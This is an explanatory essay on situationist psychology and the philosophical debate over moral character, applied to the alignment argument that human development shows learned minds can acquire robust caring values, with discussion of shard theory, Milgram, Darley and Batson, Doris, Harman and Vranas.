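# Situationist Psychology and the Stability of Human Values

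## The claim that people keep caring values as circumstances change

Situationist psychology is research on how much people's behavior depends on their surroundings rather than their personalities. Its central view, situationism, is that situations explain behavior more, and personal traits explain it less, than people expect. Its best-known evidence comes from American experiments of the 1960s and early 1970s, including Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, John Darley and Bibb Latané's bystander studies, and the Stanford prison experiment. Philosophers later used this evidence to question whether most people have the moral character that others attribute to them.

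The same evidence bears on a newer argument about artificial intelligence. Researchers in AI alignment try to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, and some of them treat human beings as proof that this is possible. A baby has almost no values, learns from experience, and often grows into an adult who cares about other people. On this optimistic view, human beings show that a learned mind can acquire caring values that hold across circumstances. A value here is something a person cares about and treats as a reason to act. It is robust to the degree that it keeps guiding conduct when the situation changes, including under pressure, temptation and power. If ordinary people drop their concern for a stranger because an official tells them to, or for a much slighter reason, the human example looks less encouraging.

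### The argument from human learning

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, two alignment researchers, made the argument in a series of essays in 2022. They write that human development is the only process researchers have observed that reliably produces agents who care about particular things in the real world, who reflect on and revise their values, and who care about each other "at least some of the time, with non-negligible probability". It happens all over the world, across large differences in genes, culture and experience.

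They conclude from this that alignment researchers should study how people come to value things. Some people care about diamonds, to use Turner's example, so some sequence of events in their brains led them to care, even if nobody understands it yet. No such process is guaranteed to exist for a theoretical machine designed to value diamonds. Turner objects that earlier alignment research started from idealized mathematical agents and asked how to get them to value something, while neglecting the billions of people who already valued things. He imagines an alien visitor who says its species solved the alignment problem but has forgotten how, and who leaves behind a few billion of the trained computers, which are made of protein and represent people. Many researchers would then make it their first priority to work out how the aliens got that far.

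One objection is that people care about each other because evolution selected for it, and nobody will put an AI system through the same evolution. Turner and Pope answer that evolution shaped a learning process, which builds each person's values from experience within a single lifetime, rather than writing values into people directly. On their account, engineers would need to understand the learning process but not recreate its evolution, much as the Wright brothers built an aircraft without re-evolving birds. Critics object that twin studies and genetic data show values to be partly heritable. Defenders reply that mathematical ability is heritable too, although the genome presumably contains no mathematics.

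Pope gave a plainer reason for the research in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about research on the risks of AI. Pope said that anyone who wants to align AI systems with human values should know what those values are, how they arise in computational terms, and how they might change. Turner and Pope think it is normal for people to want some of their values to change. Someone with a fear of spiders, for example, would usually be glad to lose it. The premise therefore concerns whether caring values survive changes that the person would not endorse on reflection.

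People also differ a great deal in how much they care about others. Some give up meat for the sake of animals that could never repay them, and some are indifferent to their own children. Turner and Pope's side of the debate considers this variation informative, whereas a pessimist would take it as a sign that the process behind caring is too unreliable to learn from. The case for learning from it rests partly on a small calculation. Picking the most caring person out of about a thousand takes only ten bits of selection, since ten successive halvings reduce 1,024 candidates to one. If so little selection finds someone far more caring than the median person, then whatever produces caring could probably produce more of it, because people would hardly differ if it were near its limit. Comparing those who came to care with those who did not should also help to identify the causes.

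Comparing people seems sound as a research strategy. The inference that there is room to go further is weaker, because observers rank people by visible conduct, mostly in familiar surroundings, and the person who looks best of a thousand there may be unremarkable elsewhere.

### Shard theory

Turner and Pope call their account of the mechanism "shard theory". They define a value as a contextual influence on decision-making, which is broad enough to include a liking for doughnuts. A shard is a group of such influences that grew out of similar past rewards. *The Shard Theory of Human Values*, a short summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, uses friendship as an example. A friend's smile activates the reward system in a person's brain. The brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to the smile, such as deciding to meet the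 friend or tell a joke. Later, when the friend is nearby, those thoughts incline the person to spend time with the friend again.

The theory rests on three assumptions about the brain:

- The local wiring of the cortex starts out mostly random, so the brain has to learn most of what the cortex comes to do.
- The brain constantly predicts what it will experience next and corrects its errors, and in this way it builds a model of the world.
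- A crude inborn reward system strengthens whatever thoughts and actions led to reward.

An inborn circuit can respond to sugar on the tongue, but Turner and Pope argue that it cannot respond to the thought of a friend in trouble, because the genome cannot specify where the concept "friend" will be in a brain that has yet to learn it.

Their longest example is a baby with a pouch of apple juice. The baby sips, tastes sugar, and becomes more likely to reach for a pouch when she sees one. Later, when she has a rough picture of the room, she happens to turn round and finds juice behind her. Her brain then also strengthens turning round when she believes there is juice behind her. After many such episodes she has a collection of habits and, eventually, plans that steer her towards juice from many starting points. At each step, the thoughts her brain strengthened were about juice, not the reward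 signal. On this account, that is why an adult who likes juice does not want a wire in the brain that stimulates the sugar circuit directly, since it would mean drinking less juice.

Concern for other people would grow in the same way. Suppose the brain has an inborn response to smiles. An adult helps a lost child find her parents at a fair, the child smiles, and the adult's brain strengthens the thoughts it was having about the child's safety. The adult comes to care about the child, not just about smiles. This step in the theory matters most to the optimist's premise, because it turns a crude reward into concern for someone else. But Turner and Pope describe their detailed account of how a value forms, which includes this step, as speculation. They rest their confidence on the theory's general assumptions.

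Shards act most strongly in situations that resemble the ones in which they formed, so shard theorists already expect behavior to vary with context. Turner and Pope apply this to the philosopher Peter Singer's thought experiment about a drowning child. Most people would ruin an expensive pair of shoes to pull the child out of a pond, yet few give the price of the shoes to save a child far away. On the shard account, people mostly learned to care about children face to face, so a child in view activates the concern and a distant one barely does. Turner and Pope explain Milgram's obedience experiments similarly. People learn to obey parents and teachers, and an authority figure activates this habit. They admit that they could not have predicted Milgram's obedience rate.

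Inconsistent conduct therefore does not refute shard theory, but the same flexibility means the theory gives little guidance about situations nobody has met before. Turner and Pope argue that it does exclude some things, such as tall sunflowers making people timid, because nothing in anyone's history of rewards would have connected the two. But one could invent a history that did, in which sunflowers remind people of quiet holidays and quiet holidays make them compliant. A theory that can be fitted to so many outcomes cannot by itself settle how robust caring is.

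Later assessments by other alignment writers have been mixed. The online discussion *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?* opens with nine theses that a writer called LawrenceC had distilled from the theory. One is that value formation is very path dependent, meaning that the order and detail of a person's experiences can greatly affect the values that result. If so, the fact that some people are caring is weak evidence that most people, with other histories, would turn out the same way. Another thesis is that "agentic" shards, the ones capable of planning, come to dominate the rest. One participant thinks the theory describes fairly well how people usually work, but finds it a better account of animals than of adult humans because it leaves out how greater intelligence and reflection change a collection of competing influences. Reflection might unite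 an adult's scattered concerns into a steadier care for others, but it might equally let some other goal dominate.

Turner argues that a value can be robust without guiding behaviour in every situation. He imagines a man who is kind and considerate everywhere except in one particular holiday home, where he becomes abusive towards his wife. As long as the man does not start out in that house, and knows how he changes there, his ordinary values will lead him to stay away and to try to get rid of the tendency. People who avoid the sweets aisle in a supermarket do the same on a smaller scale. This is a real form of robustness, and studies in which the researcher chooses the situation will tend to miss it. However, it depends on people foreseeing the situation and being free to avoid it.

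### Three strengths of the premise

"People keep caring values" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different:

1. Some people keep caring values as their circumstances change.
2. Most people keep them in ordinary life.
3. Most people would keep them under pressure, or with great power over others.

Turner and Pope's point about method requires only that some people keep caring as circumstances change. Even one person who keeps caring through hardship and temptation has a causal history worth knowing. When a critic objected that human values are not particularly stable, Turner asked which part of the argument depended on stability. He also says that he wants to find the mechanism, rather than reason from "alignment works well for dogs and people" to a forecast about slightly superhuman machines. An experiment in which most participants behave badly does not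 refute this position, provided that the rest behave well because they care. Someone who refuses a cruel order out of concern for the victim counts as an example, but someone who refuses because he dislikes taking orders does not.

Whether most people keep caring values in ordinary life is a question about how often they help, keep promises and refrain from harm. Good conduct is common in daily life, but people have many reasons for it besides care. Neighbours notice cruelty, friends withdraw, and the police may come. One criticism of Turner and Pope is that people stay decent largely because they live among others of about equal strength who respond to what they do. A high rate of decent conduct would therefore support the claim about ordinary life only to the extent that researchers can separate caring from these other reasons.

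The claim about pressure and power is the hardest to test, because most people never face the circumstances it concerns, and the few who gain great power are not a random sample. It is also the claim closest to what a forecast about AI would require. A system much more capable than its overseers would have an advantage over them that few people have ever had over anyone, and the old objection that power corrupts is strongest in such cases. Evidence that people are kind to their equals does not show how they would act with that much power.

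What a result shows depends on which claim is in question. Suppose a researcher puts a hundred people under strong pressure to harm a stranger, and seventy comply. That would be evidence against the claim about pressure, at least for pressure of that sort. The motives of the thirty who refused may be just what Turner and Pope want to study. The result would be almost no evidence of how the seventy treat their families and neighbours.

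### Values, traits and conduct

Conduct is what a person does on a given occasion. A trait is a disposition to act, and usually also to feel and notice things, in a characteristic way. Observers infer both traits and values from conduct, so they can miss a value that someone holds or see one that isn't there. A nurse who cares deeply about her patients may snap at one of them at the end of a double shift. A man with little regard for honesty may return a lost wallet because he has spotted a camera.

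A lapse can have several explanations. The person may not have noticed that anyone needed help, or may have believed the act would do no harm. They may have been too afraid to act on the value, or may have put another value, such as loyalty, first. Or they may not have cared. The value is absent only in the last case, although a value that always gives way to others is weak evidence of robustness.

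Philosophers and psychologists also distinguish traits by their breadth. A global trait, such as compassion or honesty, shows itself in every kind of situation that calls for it. Someone with global honesty tells the truth to her husband, fills in her tax return correctly and does not cheat at cards. A local trait, such as honesty in examinations, shows itself in a narrow kind of situation. A person might be honest in examinations all her life and still lie freely about money.

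This example also separates two meanings of "stable". Stability over time means behaving alike on similar occasions years apart, while stability across situations means behaving alike in different circumstances at roughly the same period of life. The liar who is honest in examinations is very stable over time but not very stable across situations. Psychologists usually measure both kinds of stability by comparing people with one another. Rank-order stability is the degree to which people keep their relative positions on a measure over time. If Anna is more generous than Ben, and Ben more generous than Carl, at both twenty and forty, their rank order is perfectly stable. Cross-situational consistency is the correlation between people's conduct in one situation and their conduct in a different one.

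Neither measure fully captures robustness, because each concerns only relative positions. If a famine halves what Anna, Ben and Carl each give away, their order stays the same even though each gives less. A researcher who wants to know whether caring survives a change of circumstances has to look at the level of caring conduct as well as the ranking.

### How researchers measure and recheck effects

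A correlation is a number from −1 to 1 that describes how closely two measures follow a straight-line relationship. At 1 they rise together exactly, at 0 there is no straight-line relationship, and at −1 one falls exactly as the other rises. If both measures follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.3 means that about 60 per cent of the people in the top half on one measure are also in the top half on the other, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

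Correlations also let us quantify the doubt about choosing the most caring person in a thousand. On a bell curve, that person is on average about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, where a standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of individuals from the average. If caring conduct in ordinary life correlates at 0.3 with caring conduct under pressure, the same person will on average be only about one standard deviation above the mean under pressure, a level roughly one person in six reaches. At a correlation of 0.8, the figure would be about 2.6, which is still exceptional. The benefit of the ten bits of selection therefore depends heavily on cross-situational consistency, which psychologists can measure.

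Experiments usually compare groups, and researchers report the result as a standardized effect size, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. If one group gives $12 to charity on average, another gives $10, and the standard deviation within each group is $4, the effect size is 0.5. If donations follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of the more generous group give more than the average member of the other. An effect of that size is worth knowing about, but many people in the less generous group still give more than people in the other. A difference between averages is therefore evidence that the situation matters, but it does not rule out important differences between individuals.

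Researchers can check a finding by direct or conceptual replication. Suppose a psychologist asks bus passengers for small change and reports that people on crowded buses give less than people on nearly empty ones. In a direct replication, another team follows the original method as closely as possible, making the same request of new passengers on the same kinds of bus. In a conceptual replication, a team tests the same hypothesis by a different method, such as comparing donations in full and nearly empty waiting rooms. If a direct replication includes enough passengers to detect the reported effect but doesn't find it, the original finding is in doubt. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because crowding might affect giving on buses but not in waiting rooms.

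A reanalysis re-examines a study's original data, recordings or records without new participants. For example, someone might go back to the psychologist's notebooks and discover that a third of the passengers who "refused" on crowded buses had never heard the question. The count of refusals would be the same, but it would no longer be good evidence that crowding makes people mean.

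## The case against stable character

The philosophers who doubt that most people have moral character took their evidence from an older dispute in psychology. In 1928, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May reported that schoolchildren who cheated in one setting were often honest in another. In 1968, the psychologist Walter Mischel reviewed decades of such research and argued that personality measures only weakly predict what someone will do in a particular situation. The "person-situation debate" that followed ran into the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), people who lived through it later called it traumatic and compared it to warfare.

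Many psychologists had moved on from the situationist debate by the time philosophers joined it. In 1991 Lee Ross and Richard Nisbett summarized the experiments in *The Person and the Situation*, and Owen Flanagan wrote the first sustained discussion of them by a philosopher. From the late 1990s John Doris and Gilbert Harman argued much more forcefully against a picture of moral character that goes back to Aristotle. He held that a good person has firm dispositions and never acts hatefully or meanly, even in misfortune. Few psychologists today would defend the boldest situationist claims of the 1970s, but they can believe in personality traits and still reject this narrower idea of moral character.

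### Doris's argument from inconsistency

People expect good character to hold in circumstances where nobody has yet seen it. If Jim is courageous, his friends assume he will do his duty on a sinking ship, although they have only known him on land. Doris, in *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), argues that this confidence is mostly misplaced. In his 2002 book *Lack of Character* he gave the kind of trait he doubts, the global trait, three marks:

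- **Consistency:** the person acts on the trait across very different situations that call for it, including ones that make it hard.
- **Stability:** the person acts on it again and again in similar situations.
- **Evaluative integration:** good traits tend to occur with other good traits, so that a generous person is more likely to be compassionate than callous.

Doris's argument then takes three steps:

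1. If global traits typically ordered people's conduct, systematic observation would find people acting consistently across the situations that call for each trait.
2. Systematic observation does not find this consistency.
3. So global traits do not typically order people's conduct.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The claim that observation fails to find consistency depends entirely on experimental results. The opening premise depends partly on what "trait" means, but it also assumes that the experiments are a fair test. Someone who thinks picking up a stranger's dropped papers has little to do with compassion will not accept a paper-dropping study as evidence about compassion.

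Doris's case depends on trivial influences having large effects on conduct, not just on people behaving badly. In some of his favorite experiments, most people behaved well under one condition and badly under another, and the two conditions differed in something slight, such as whether a caller had found a coin in a phone booth, a passer-by was in a hurry, or a lawnmower was running nearby. A compassionate person's willingness to help should not depend on finding a coin. Doris and Stich (2012) write in *As a Matter of Fact* that the troubling thing is how insubstantial these influences seem. An experiment therefore doesn't support the argument if its effect shrinks on replication, or if participants had a respectable reason for what they did. The coin study has already run into replication problems, although the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that many other studies of mood and helping found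 a similar pattern.

Doris accepts that people have lasting dispositions, including local traits, which can be very narrow. A woman might reliably help with dropped papers when she has just found a dime and reliably walk on when she has not. He expects most people to have fragmented personalities, made up of many such traits, some admirable and some not. One of his examples is Eduard Wirths, a doctor who secretly treated Jewish patients after the Nazis had made it illegal, and who later became a war criminal at Auschwitz. Doris also argues that people usually see their friends in a few recurring settings, so the settings may account for much of the regularity that makes a friend seem thoroughly dependable.

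This answer is plausible, but if a coin is enough to make two situations count as different, almost any pattern of conduct can count as a set of local traits. To predict anything with traits this narrow, a psychologist would have to know beforehand which differences between situations matter.

Doris also separates two ideas that are easy to confuse. One is that people differ from one another less than expected, and the other is that their dispositions give way more easily than expected. The disposition to recoil from severe pain is robust, but everyone has it, so it doesn't distinguish one person from another. The same could be true of a value. If nearly every parent kept caring for a child through poverty, illness and war, that value would be robust, but a researcher who looked only for differences between parents would find little.

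Doris's most useful example for values more generally is a dinner invitation. A colleague with whom you have long flirted invites you over while your spouse is away. Doris advises declining over the phone, when it is easier, because even if you value fidelity, you may not act on that value after some wine. Turner's considerate man uses the same strategy when he stays away from the holiday home where he turns abusive. In both cases the person acts on the value when choosing which situation to enter. Doris also warns, as Turner's example does not, that many dangerous features of situations are subtle, such as running a few minutes late, and that people cannot avoid a danger they don't recognize.

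Doris's reply to some defenders of virtue is more threatening to values. These defenders, whose view he associates with the philosopher John McDowell, hold that virtue is chiefly a reliable ability to see what matters in a situation. If so, the experiments might show only that acting well is hard. Doris answers that situations can also interfere with this ability. Darley and Batson, who studied hurried passers-by, thought that some failed to help a man because haste kept them from noticing that he needed it. People cannot act on a value when they don't notice that the situation calls for it, though they may still care and might be horrified to learn what they had walked past.

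Doris's conclusion is about what people are typically like. He allows that the experiments are compatible with a few people being truly virtuous, so his conclusion does not contradict the weakest version of the optimist's premise, that some people keep caring values.

### Harman and the attribution error

Harman went further, suggesting in 1999 that there might be "no such thing as character". Joel Kupperman, a critic, quotes him in *Indispensability of Character* (2001) as holding that, apart from random variation, a person of a given character will do pretty much what anyone else would do in the same situation. Doris, more guardedly, thinks the safest prediction is that a person will act much as most others would in the same situation, but he allows that local traits sometimes make people act differently.

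Harman's main reason is the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain someone's action by their character while overlooking the situation as they saw it. Suppose a man strides past a woman who has dropped her shopping. An onlooker who doesn't know the man is late for a hospital appointment decides that he is callous. If people regularly make this mistake, they will believe in character traits whether or not such traits exist, so the feeling that character is obvious will be no evidence for it.

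Harman (2009), in *Skepticism about Character Traits*, compares everyday confidence in character with a psychotherapist's confidence in a favorite treatment. The therapist has seen patients improve, but this experience cannot show that the treatment worked. Harman also compares beliefs about character with folk physics, the untrained ideas people have about how objects move. A psychologist can study those ideas carefully without learning any physics. In Harman's view, personality psychologists have likewise studied what people believe about traits, while social psychologists have tested whether those beliefs are accurate.

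Harman's description of personality psychology is too sweeping. Doris's own notes cite Seymour Epstein, a personality psychologist who argued that averaging large numbers of observed acts can reveal broad trends in a person's conduct. Epstein's evidence concerns what people do, so Harman cannot dismiss it as folk belief.

By 2009 Harman had softened his claim. He wrote that social psychology does not demonstrate that there are no character traits, but only undermines the confidence that there obviously are. The attribution error could not have supported a stronger claim, because a belief held for bad reasons can still be true. Even the weaker claim depends on the empirical premise that the error is common in ordinary life as well as in laboratories. Clarke disputes that premise in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits* and argues that the experimental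 results have other explanations.

The attribution error bears on the argument from human learning. Turner and Pope start from the observation that human development reliably produces people who care about each other, but Harman distrusts everyday judgments about who cares. A man who is kind to his neighbors may be responding to what they expect of him. The same error can also make people look worse than they are. Someone who watches a participant in Milgram's experiment obey, and concludes that he cares nothing for the victim, also infers character from conduct and neglects the situation. Anyone who accepts Harman's argument should be as cautious about inferring indifference from a lapse as about inferring compassion from a kind act.

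Harman concluded from this that societies should put less effort into building character and more into arranging institutions so that people do not end up in situations where they will act badly. He illustrated this with the political theorist Russell Hardin's account of the wars in the former Yugoslavia. Hardin argued that when resources are scarce, a coalition needs an easy way to tell its members from outsiders, and ethnicity provides one. The fear that one group will organize then leads the others to organize first. If Hardin is right, changing the incentives could reduce the violence without changing anyone's character. Observers often blamed ancient ethnic hatreds instead, which suggested that outsiders could do nothing.

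### Vranas on people who are neither good nor bad

Peter Vranas noticed that the experiments contain a good deal of admirable conduct as well. Vranas (2004), in *The Indeterminacy Paradox*, uses "fragmented" more strictly than Doris does. For him, fragmented people are those who do or would act deplorably in an indefinitely long and varied list of situations, and admirably in another such list. Deplorable acts are seriously blameworthy, and admirable ones go well beyond duty. He then argues:

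1. Most people are fragmented.
2. A fragmented person is neither good, nor bad, nor in between.
3. So most people are neither good, nor bad, nor in between.

The claim that most people are fragmented is empirical. As evidence that most people would sometimes behave deplorably, Vranas cites Milgram's obedience experiments and the Stanford prison experiment. He estimates that about 80 per cent of Milgram's participants went at least halfway up the shock machine, and that about 80 per cent were confident that the shocks were real and painful. Multiplying these figures gives 64 per cent who obeyed despite believing they were causing pain. This assumes that belief and obedience were unrelated, but even if every doubter obeyed, believers who obeyed would still make up 60 per cent of the participants. The argument is weaker in assuming that participants reported their beliefs accurately in a questionnaire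 afterwards.

He draws on less famous studies for the admirable side. Russell Clark and Larry Word staged an accident in which a technician seemed to be electrocuted as a student walked past. All but one of the students helped. About seven in ten of the helpers directly separated the technician from the equipment and wires, and nearly two thirds of these had no training or experience with electronics. In Thomas Moriarty's experiments, a stranger on a beach or in a restaurant asked someone to watch her belongings, and a "thief" then took them. All 18 people who had agreed to watch ran after the thief and stopped him. When the stranger had asked only for a light, 5 out of 44 did so. Moriarty's results support the claim that ordinary people will take risks for a stranger, and also the claim that whether they do so can depend on a brief request.

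Vranas admits that two kinds of experiment on each side do not make an indefinitely long list, but argues that psychologists with more ingenuity and fewer ethical scruples could keep adding situations. Perhaps they could, but researchers designed the deplorable situations to bring out bad conduct, so such a list would be little evidence of how often people meet similar ones.

What most people do in each situation also doesn't establish what any one person does across all of them. Suppose 60 per cent of people would each act deplorably in every situation on one list, and 60 per cent would each act admirably in every situation on another. As few as 20 per cent might belong to both groups. Vranas addresses this problem in an appendix and estimates that at least about 71 per cent of people are fragmented, which leaves up to 29 per cent who may not be. He thinks Harman was wrong to dismiss this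 minority. Harman had pointed out that every participant in Milgram's first published study gave shocks of up to 300 volts, but in that version the victim did not protest before 300 volts.

The claim that a fragmented person is neither good, nor bad, nor in between is philosophical, so no replication could settle it. Vranas compares such a person to a lake with many hot and many cold areas, which has no overall temperature and is certainly not lukewarm. He also offers a proof, which assumes that if one person acts much better than another in many situations and much worse in many others, neither is the better person overall. Any fragmented person, say Frank, can be compared with a bad person who acts deplorably wherever Frank acts admirably, and neutrally everywhere else. Frank acts much better than this person in the first set of situations and much worse in those where Frank acts deplorably,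 so Frank is not the better person overall. But anyone who is good or in between is better than every bad person, so Frank is neither good nor in between. A similar comparison with a suitable good person shows that he is not bad.

One objection to Vranas's argument is that we can judge character by averaging behavior, just as teachers average grades and count a student with many high marks and a few poor ones as good. Vranas replies that averaging would let enough good deeds make up for repeated atrocities. But he concedes that his own view also has a counterintuitive result, since a dictator who murdered millions would not count as bad if he had also risked his life for strangers in many other situations. In *Against Moral Character Evaluations* (2009), he argues instead that people are almost never justified in judging anyone good, bad or in between.

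The optimist's premise does not depend on whether a person is good or bad overall, so only the empirical half of Vranas's argument is relevant to it. That half is compatible with people having caring values. Vranas considers a parent who does not want to beat his children but keeps losing his temper, and says that such a parent is not good, though perhaps not bad either. The parent may well love his children, but his love is not robust, because he stops acting on it when he is angry.

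Vranas also gives less credit than Turner does for avoiding temptation. He describes a man who never goes to bars because he knows he would start shooting people there. Vranas thinks this man is better than someone with the same tendency who takes no precautions, but still not good, because what he would do in a bar counts against him. Turner could agree that the man isn't good and still say that his concern for others is working, since it keeps him out of bars. They would disagree only if robustness required him to be safe in a bar. Robustness surely does require that if the claim is that people keep caring values under pressure, because pressure often arrives without warning.

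### Merritt on character that depends on company

Maria Merritt, in *Virtue Ethics and Situationist Personality Psychology* (2000), draws a more hopeful conclusion from the same experiments. She suggests that steady conduct may depend on steady social surroundings and still be a virtue. Aristotle expects a good person to be reliable in any company, but Merritt draws on David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher, who thought of virtues as qualities that are useful or agreeable to their possessors and to other people. A judge who takes no bribes for thirty years, in a court where her colleagues would be appalled if she did, has been useful to everyone who appeared before her, even if she would have been corrupt in a corrupt court.

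Harman discusses the idea using a harsher example, the possibility that citizens of Connecticut in the 1930s would have behaved as German citizens did if they had lived in Germany. If they would have, and if character includes what a person would do elsewhere, the two groups had equally bad characters. As Harman presents Merritt's account, traits exist within particular social contexts and imply nothing about others, so those who tolerated the persecution of the Jews were horrible people in a way that those in Connecticut were not. Harman finds such traits easier to believe in because they require only regularities in what people actually do.

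Merritt's proposal also rests on an empirical premise, that conduct stays steady in large part because of people's social surroundings. The famous experiments support this premise only indirectly. They usually put strangers together for an hour or less, away from family and friends, so at most they indicate what can happen when the usual social support is missing. A proper test would follow people as they change jobs, friends or countries. Mark Alfano, a philosopher who later developed a related view, describes one way this support might work. He argues that calling people virtuous can be a self-fulfilling prophecy, since adults become more generous when others tell them they are generous.

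If values work as Merritt thinks virtues do, the optimist's premise could be true of ordinary life, where most people's surroundings change slowly. But the premise also concerns what people would do if their circumstances changed, and her account doesn't guarantee that their values would hold. This is most worrying when someone gains great power over others, because they often lose the colleagues who would object and the neighbors who could walk away. Part of the answer may be that people choose their company. Someone who cares about being honest can look for honest colleagues and leave when they stop being honest, in which case some of the steadiness comes from the person.

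## The case for stable character

Harman and Doris provoked a large response. The Philosophers' Magazine's *How Little We Know About Character* counts over fifty articles and at least a dozen books and edited volumes on whether people really have virtues and what follows if they don't. Most of the philosophers who responded criticized the sceptics. Some accept that most participants in the experiments failed but deny that this matters. Others deny that the experiments tested character at all. Even a successful defense of virtue can be bad news for the optimist, because a theory of what good people are like can be true even if most people don't keep caring values.

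### Virtue may be rare

The most common reply is that virtue ethics never predicted that most people would behave well. Plato and Aristotle both thought virtue was rare, and Aristotle wrote that most people avoid wrongdoing out of fear of punishment rather than shame. An experiment in which most participants behave badly is roughly what he would have expected, so it does not refute his account of a good person.

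An undated conference paper, *Character and Situation*, refines this reply with Aristotle's types of character. Virtuous people want to do what they should. Continent people do it despite wanting something else, and incontinent people know what they should do but often give in. Vicious people act badly without any inner conflict. A small influence such as a good mood should mostly affect the continent and the incontinent.

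Suppose that 100 people include 10 who are virtuous, 30 continent, 45 incontinent and 15 vicious. In an ordinary mood, all the virtuous people help a stranger, along with 20 of the continent and 10 of the incontinent, for a total of 40. In a good mood, all the virtuous people still help, along with 28 of the continent and 32 of the incontinent, for a total of 70. The group's average changes a lot even though the virtuous people behave the same way in both moods. A comparison of group averages therefore can't show that nobody is virtuous. Researchers would have to watch the same people repeatedly to find out whether anyone is.

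Averages still limit how many people could be consistently helpful, because anyone who would help under all conditions would also help under the worst one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology*, only 10 per cent of the hurried passers-by in Darley and Batson's study helped. Allowing for sampling error, this means that no more than about 10 per cent of such people would have helped whether or not they were in a hurry. If the situation really called for help, only a small minority were virtuous.

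Doris and Stich concede that no experiment could prove virtue impossible, but they think the burden of proof has shifted, because the results are equally compatible with nobody being able to become virtuous. They also point out that virtue ethics has traditionally promised a program of moral education, but its defenders have been vague about which kinds of upbringing produce good people. The encyclopedia article adds that participants in the Stanford prison experiment fell short of minimal decency, not just of a high ideal. An account of a few moral experts doesn't explain how everyone else could become decent.

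Some defenders now answer that people acquire virtue through long practice, as they acquire skill at chess. That would help explain why virtue is rare, but skills tend to be narrow. Experts on baseball trivia remember baseball material unusually well but remember other material no better than anyone else. If kindness is like this, a nurse could become extremely kind to her patients without treating her rivals any better.

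The rarity reply still lets the optimist claim that some people keep caring values, which is all that Turner and Pope's point about method requires. The reply is much harder to combine with the stronger claims. A defender who agrees that most people failed a fair test can hardly also hold that most people would keep caring under pressure. Aristotle's remark about penalties also undermines the claim about ordinary life, since critics of Turner and Pope explain most people's decency the same way.

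Optimists can find a little support in the sceptics' own work. Doris and Stich mention Oskar Schindler, a philandering war profiteer who rescued Jews from the Nazis, and argue that people who are far from virtuous sometimes do the right thing for the right reasons. If so, caring is more common than virtue, though it may still be unreliable.

### How the person sees the situation

Sreenivasan (2002), in *Errors about errors*, accepts the experimental data for the sake of argument but denies that they test character traits. He first objects that the experiments ignore how participants themselves understood the situation. Swanson, in *John Doris' Excellence Adventure*, gives the example of someone who finds a $100 bill on the floor of a department store. Whether this is a test of honesty may depend on how the finder sees it. A man who would never take money from a till might keep the bill because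 he thinks that lost cash belongs to whoever finds it. He may be wrong about that, but by his own standards he is honest in both cases.

Sreenivasan also objects that some of the behavior is only marginally connected to the trait in question, and that the experiments don't account for whether a response was right or wrong. A child who lies to protect a friend from a bully would get the same score as one who lies to avoid punishment.

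In 1928, Hartshorne and May wrote that people behave similarly in different situations to the extent that the situations are alike and that people have experienced and understood them as occasions for honesty or deception (quoted in Alzola, 2012, *The Possibility of Virtue*). Some of the inconsistency they found may therefore have come from children who didn't see a party game and a school test as the same kind of occasion.

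A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that people are honest. Someone who thinks that cheating on expense claims, tax returns and insurance forms harms no one may be consistent in his own eyes, but his employer would be unwise to trust him. Sreenivasan's reply also fits some experiments better than others. For example, it is hard to see why finding a coin would change whether a person thinks he should help a stranger pick up dropped papers.

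A person can hold a value for life and seldom notice occasions to act on it, which is a problem for the optimist. Power could easily have this effect. An official who once thought of the people in front of him as neighbors in difficulty may come to think of them as cases to close. He might sincerely say that he cares about his neighbors as much as ever. His value would have survived the change in his circumstances, but it would not be robust, because it would no longer guide what he does.

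### Virtue as practical reasoning

Rachana Kamtekar argued in 2004 that the traits situationists attack have very little to do with character as virtue ethicists have traditionally understood it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view, a virtue is a disposition to respond appropriately in judgment, feeling and action. It requires practical wisdom, the ability to deliberate well about what contributes to a good life in general. Julia Annas makes a similar complaint. A brave person may fight one time and run away another, and an observer who only counted fights would call her inconsistent even if she had judged both situations correctly. Alzola concludes that psychologists cannot infer virtues from overt behavior.

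This reply suggests a kinder reading of Darley and Batson's experiment. The hurried participants had agreed to give a talk, and perhaps they thought that the people waiting for them had the stronger claim. Batson and several colleagues tested a similar idea in 1978, in a study that Snow (2013), in *May You Live in Interesting Times*, accuses the sceptics of ignoring. Participants had to deliver data to another building and came across a man who was slumped over and moaning. The researchers varied whether participants were in a hurry and whether they believed that others were counting on the data. There were ten people in each group, and these are the numbers who stopped to help:

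| | Others counting on them | Nobody counting on them |
|---|---|---|
| In a hurry | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Not in a hurry | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

Hurry made almost no difference when nobody was relying on the delivery. Batson's team concluded that the people who walked past were torn over whom to help rather than callous. The groups were small, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern counts against the view that hurry alone suppressed compassion. The participants apparently responded to an obligation, but they may not have reasoned well, since most people would think helping a moaning man more urgent than delivering data.

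Sceptics reply that many influences on conduct, such as finding a coin, are not reasons. Some of Darley and Batson's participants failed to notice the man, so they can't have weighed his needs against their appointment. In a 2010 chapter, Merritt, Doris and Harman extended the criticism from conduct to reasoning, arguing that people often act against values they sincerely endorse because automatic mental processes outside their awareness guide much of what they do. Their evidence included priming experiments, in which cues that people don't consciously register affect their behavior. In one, participants unscrambled sentences containing words about rudeness or politeness and then behaved more rudely or politely. If reasoning is as fragmented as conduct, it can't be what unifies a person's character.

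Snow answers that automatic processes can serve a person's values as well as subvert them. A mother who has long wanted to be a good parent no longer has to deliberate when her child cries, but she still adjusts her response as she learns what is wrong. Snow also cites research in which temptations brought to mind the goals they threatened. Badhwar (2014), in *Reasoning about Wrong Reasons, No Reasons, and Reasons of Virtue*, points out that almost every ethical theory requires people to act for the right reasons and to control their actions rationally. If automatic processes made this impossible, they would threaten all of those theories, not just virtue ethics.

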